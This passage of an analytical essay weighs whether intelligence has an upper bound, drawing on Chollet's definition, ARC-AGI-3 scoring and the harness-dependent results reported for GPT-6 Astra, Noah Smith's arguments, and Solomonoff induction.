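Intelligence can also make a scarce input more productive. Suppose a better model chooses experiments so well that a laboratory learns from 50 what it used to learn from 100. This has the same effect as doubling the laboratory, and in the worked example it raises the ceiling from 2 to 4. Kording and Marinescu's general formula includes a productivity factor for physical input, but they fix it at 1. They could reply that choosing experiments well is already part of what intelligence contributes, and that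 the savings end once no experiment is wasted, in which case the disagreement is about how wasteful laboratories are today.

The evidence on that question is thin. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, a GPT-4-era blog post from Second Thoughts, considers AI research, where the scarce input is computing hardware. It reaches no conclusion on whether a superintelligent system would be three times as productive as people or a thousand times. Three times is plausible if each advance depends on a lot of routine work, while a thousand times would require that researchers regularly miss breakthroughs their existing data already support.

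Spending patterns could reveal the elasticity over time. If intelligence became ten times cheaper relative to physical input and σ were ½, firms would buy 3.2 times as much intelligence per unit of physical input, and their spending on intelligence relative to physical input would fall by about two-thirds. If σ were 2, relative spending would rise tenfold. Early data are hard to interpret. At the company He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, but many developers were only just starting to use it.

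A firm could get a clearer answer from an experiment that gives some teams a better model, others more reviewers, and a third group both. If review were the bottleneck, extra reviewers would increase releases more than the better model would, and teams with both would gain more than the sum of the two separate gains. A pharmaceutical company could run the same test with laboratory staff and equipment in place of reviewers, which would come closer to measuring the elasticity that Kording and Marinescu had to assume.

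## Chollet's claim that intelligence itself has an upper bound

Kording and Marinescu let intelligence grow without limit and attribute the ceiling on output to scarce physical inputs. The AI researcher François Chollet thinks intelligence itself has a limit. In March 2026 he wrote on X that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes and disputes this post. Chollet compares intelligence to the roundness of a ball, which more polishing barely improves once the ball is almost a perfect sphere. He says people wrongly imagine intelligence as something like height, which can always increase.

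Chollet grants that even smart individuals fall somewhat short of the bound. He also expects machines to have other advantages, such as faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. But he counts these separately from intelligence, and he thinks people can already get most of them through external tools.

### Why a conversion ratio has a maximum

The claim builds on Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. In simplified form:

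intelligence = skill acquired on new tasks / (prior knowledge + experience)

By this definition, if two people start equally ignorant of a card game and become equally good at it, the one who needed fewer rounds is more intelligent. Prior knowledge counts against a system because a program has not learned the right moves if its designer built them in. According to The Decoder, Chollet compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones.

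A guessing game shows why such a ratio has a maximum. One player picks a number from 1 to 1,000, and the other asks yes-or-no questions. Each answer can at best halve the possibilities, so nine answers can distinguish only 512 numbers, and no strategy guarantees success in nine questions. Halving the range each time guarantees it in ten. Switching to this method saves about 490 questions on average for someone who tries the numbers one by one, but only two for someone who already manages in 12.

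A player who thinks faster will finish sooner, and one who knows that the number is a birth year will need fewer questions. Neither is more intelligent by Chollet's definition, which separates intelligence from speed and prior knowledge.

Chollet's argument requires both that a best possible ratio exists and that able humans are near it. The guessing game supports only the first claim. For real learning, such as discovering a law of physics, nobody has worked out the minimum experience needed. Nor does anybody know how to measure the prior knowledge that people inherit through evolution. The distance to the bound matters because a perfect learner would be 1.25 times as efficient as able people if they achieve 80% of the best possible ratio, but 100 times as efficient if they achieve 1%.

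### A test of learning efficiency

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test this kind of efficiency. It consists of 135 turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by pressing a few keys or clicking on cells. Later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones.

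The design addresses both prior knowledge and experience. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity, and avoid letters, numbers and cultural symbols. The foundation measures experience by counting only the actions that affect the game, so a player's reasoning does not count, however long it takes.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished. The human baseline for a level, h, is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If an agent completes the level in a actions, the official scoring program, as described in *VISTA* (2026), gives it

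level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

An agent scores 25% if it uses twice as many actions as the baseline, and 1% if it uses ten times as many. Unfinished levels score zero. Later levels carry more weight, so the last level of a five-level game is worth a third of the total. A game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

The score combines failure and inefficiency into one number. An agent that matches the baseline on four levels of a five-level game and fails the fifth scores 67%, as does an agent that finishes all five but uses 22% more actions than the baseline on each.

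A score of 100% is also much higher than an average person would get, because the baseline leaves out everyone who failed to complete a level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from records of play that the average human tester scored 48% on the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones used for official results.

### From under 1% to 62.7%

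At ARC-AGI-3's release, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. It had initially scored 0.25% under stricter rules that compared agents with the second-best of ten people, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness.

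Some of the rise may come from training on similar puzzles, which by Chollet's definition adds prior knowledge rather than intelligence. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, though this does not show that Opus 5 trained on such games. On Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzles, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it did on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor in one game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way.

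The foundation had found signs of this problem on its earlier benchmarks. While solving an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched the grid's numbers to the benchmark's colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as strong evidence that the model's training data included many ARC puzzles. The foundation designed the new benchmark's private games to differ from the public ones, which makes this kind of preparation less useful but does not rule it out.

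### Two scores for one model

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. On the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations. The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

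| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored higher with the adapter at the lowest setting than on the standard harness at the highest. Some reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives Astra's like-for-like score as 62.7%.

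OpenAI had tested the effect of memory in July using GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output.

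The 37-point gap between Astra's best scores is not due to the adapter alone. The adapter contains no hints about the games, and the reasoning it preserves is Astra's own. A person who forgot their train of thought after every move would also play badly. Sol had similar memory settings in OpenAI's experiment and still scored only 38.3% on the easier public games, so Astra must be much better at using what it remembers. How much a harness helps depends on the model, so the success can't be divided into fixed shares for each.

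Other harnesses contain human knowledge of the games. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying a few public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the model still scored 0.0% on another. Much of the credit for the 97.1% belongs to the researchers, who had worked out a strategy that did not transfer. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet likewise rejects harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer, provided testers report the settings and the cost.

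The two harness results support Chollet's distinction between intelligence and memory, since better memory raised the score without any change to the model. They also show how much memory can matter to completing a task. A firm that uses an agent has no reason to care whether intelligence or memory got the task done.

### Above the human baseline

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before launch, ARC Prize had expected AI to need more exploration than people, even in games it could solve.

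The official score barely reflects this lead. A level reaches the cap of 1.15 when an agent uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, because 1/√1.15 is about 0.93. An agent that uses half as many actions as the baseline therefore scores the same as one that uses a tenth as many. The bonus above 1 can only make up for weaker levels in the same game, since no game can score more than 100%. Because this ceiling comes from the scoring method, a score near 100% cannot show how far above humans the bound on intelligence lies.

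The action counts are more informative. If Astra needs about half as many actions as a typical person who finishes a level, such people cannot be within a few percent of the bound in these games. This is only weak evidence against Chollet, because his claim is about able people and the foundation recruited members of the public without selecting them for skill. Astra may also have started with more knowledge of similar games.

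The foundation's records could narrow down the answer. For each level, the foundation records the fewest actions any tester needed on a first attempt and estimates the fewest possible for a player who already knows the rules. To use invented numbers, suppose the baseline is 40 actions, the best tester took 25, Astra took 20, and someone who knew the rules could finish in 15. A perfect learner could then beat Astra by at most five actions, and probably by fewer, because it would still have to discover the rules. The same calculation with the real numbers would give an upper limit on the remaining gains for every level.

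It would do so only for small games with fixed rules and a definite goal. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence, and it warns that the benchmark lacks the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. In science, nobody knows the shortest route to an undiscovered law.

### Large gains without a better learner

The economics writer Noah Smith argues that AI could greatly increase productivity even if people are already close to the bound. His simplest reason is that AI can be copied. The number of human minds depends on birth rates, but a company can run more AI agents by building more data centres, and can build more robots for physical work.

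Smith also expects gains from AI's ability to handle data. The German company Zeiss, for example, makes mirrors so smooth that if one were as large as Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. The method is not written down. It consists of many small techniques spread among employees, some of whom use them without realising it. If sensors recorded everything in a factory, AI could find such techniques and suggest improvements much faster than people could.

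Smith's most speculative reason is that some patterns may be too complex for people to understand but not for machines. Linguists never reduced conversation to simple laws, yet language models learned to converse. He suggests that economics or turbulent air might contain similar regularities. But some of these subjects may be chaotic, and then some error would remain no matter how much data a machine could handle.

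None of these gains requires a better conversion ratio, so Smith's argument is compatible with an upper bound on intelligence. He disagrees with Chollet's view that groups of people with computers can come close to matching the advantages of machines. Smith argues that members of a group can share only the patterns that one person can notice and explain to another.

Towell makes a related objection about working memory. A notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner can think about the relationships between only about seven at a time. Towell's example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which depend on simultaneous interactions between many parts of the molecule. But AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 known structures, so its success shows the value of capacity rather than an ability to learn more from each example.

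Towell accepts that people are close to the optimum in learning from few examples, but only for the kinds of problems that human ancestors faced. Towell bases this argument on the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that all learning methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems, including those in worlds with no patterns. One method could still be best for the problems that arise in our world, so the theorem does not show that people are far from the optimum on those problems.

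### How good the best possible learner could be

A more direct objection is that the best possible learner might need far less experience than any human. Solomonoff induction is a mathematical model of such a learner. It takes every computer program that could have produced the observations so far, gives each program of n bits a weight of 2^(−n), and averages their predictions using those weights. Shorter programs therefore count for more, and each new observation eliminates or reduces the influence of programs that fit it badly.

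For a sequence of zeros and ones, the method's total expected error has a limit. If q is the true chance that the next digit is one and p is the method's forecast, the expected sum of (p − q)² over the whole sequence is at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the true process. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the limit is about 350, so the expected number of forecasts that miss the true chance by 0.1 or more is at most about 35,000, even in an endless sequence.

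Many physical laws can be written in a few lines, yet people needed centuries of observation to find them. This suggests that an ideal learner could have found them from much less data, but does not prove it, because early scientists also lacked instruments and few people were looking for the laws.

Chollet could reply that no computer can run Solomonoff induction, because it would have to examine infinitely many programs, and that the relevant bound is the one for learners that could exist. But that bound depends on computing power, since a learner that can check more explanations against each observation may need fewer observations. Speed and memory would then partly determine the conversion ratio instead of being separate from it.

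Astra's results on the standard harness give this argument some support. Raising the reasoning effort from low to maximum lifted its score from 17.5% to 62.7%, though the 35.2% it scored with no reasoning effort does not fit the pattern. The official score counts only actions and completed levels, so more thinking helped Astra get more from each action without counting against it. If Astra played each of the 55 test games once, the maximum-effort run cost about $475 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt before bonuses.
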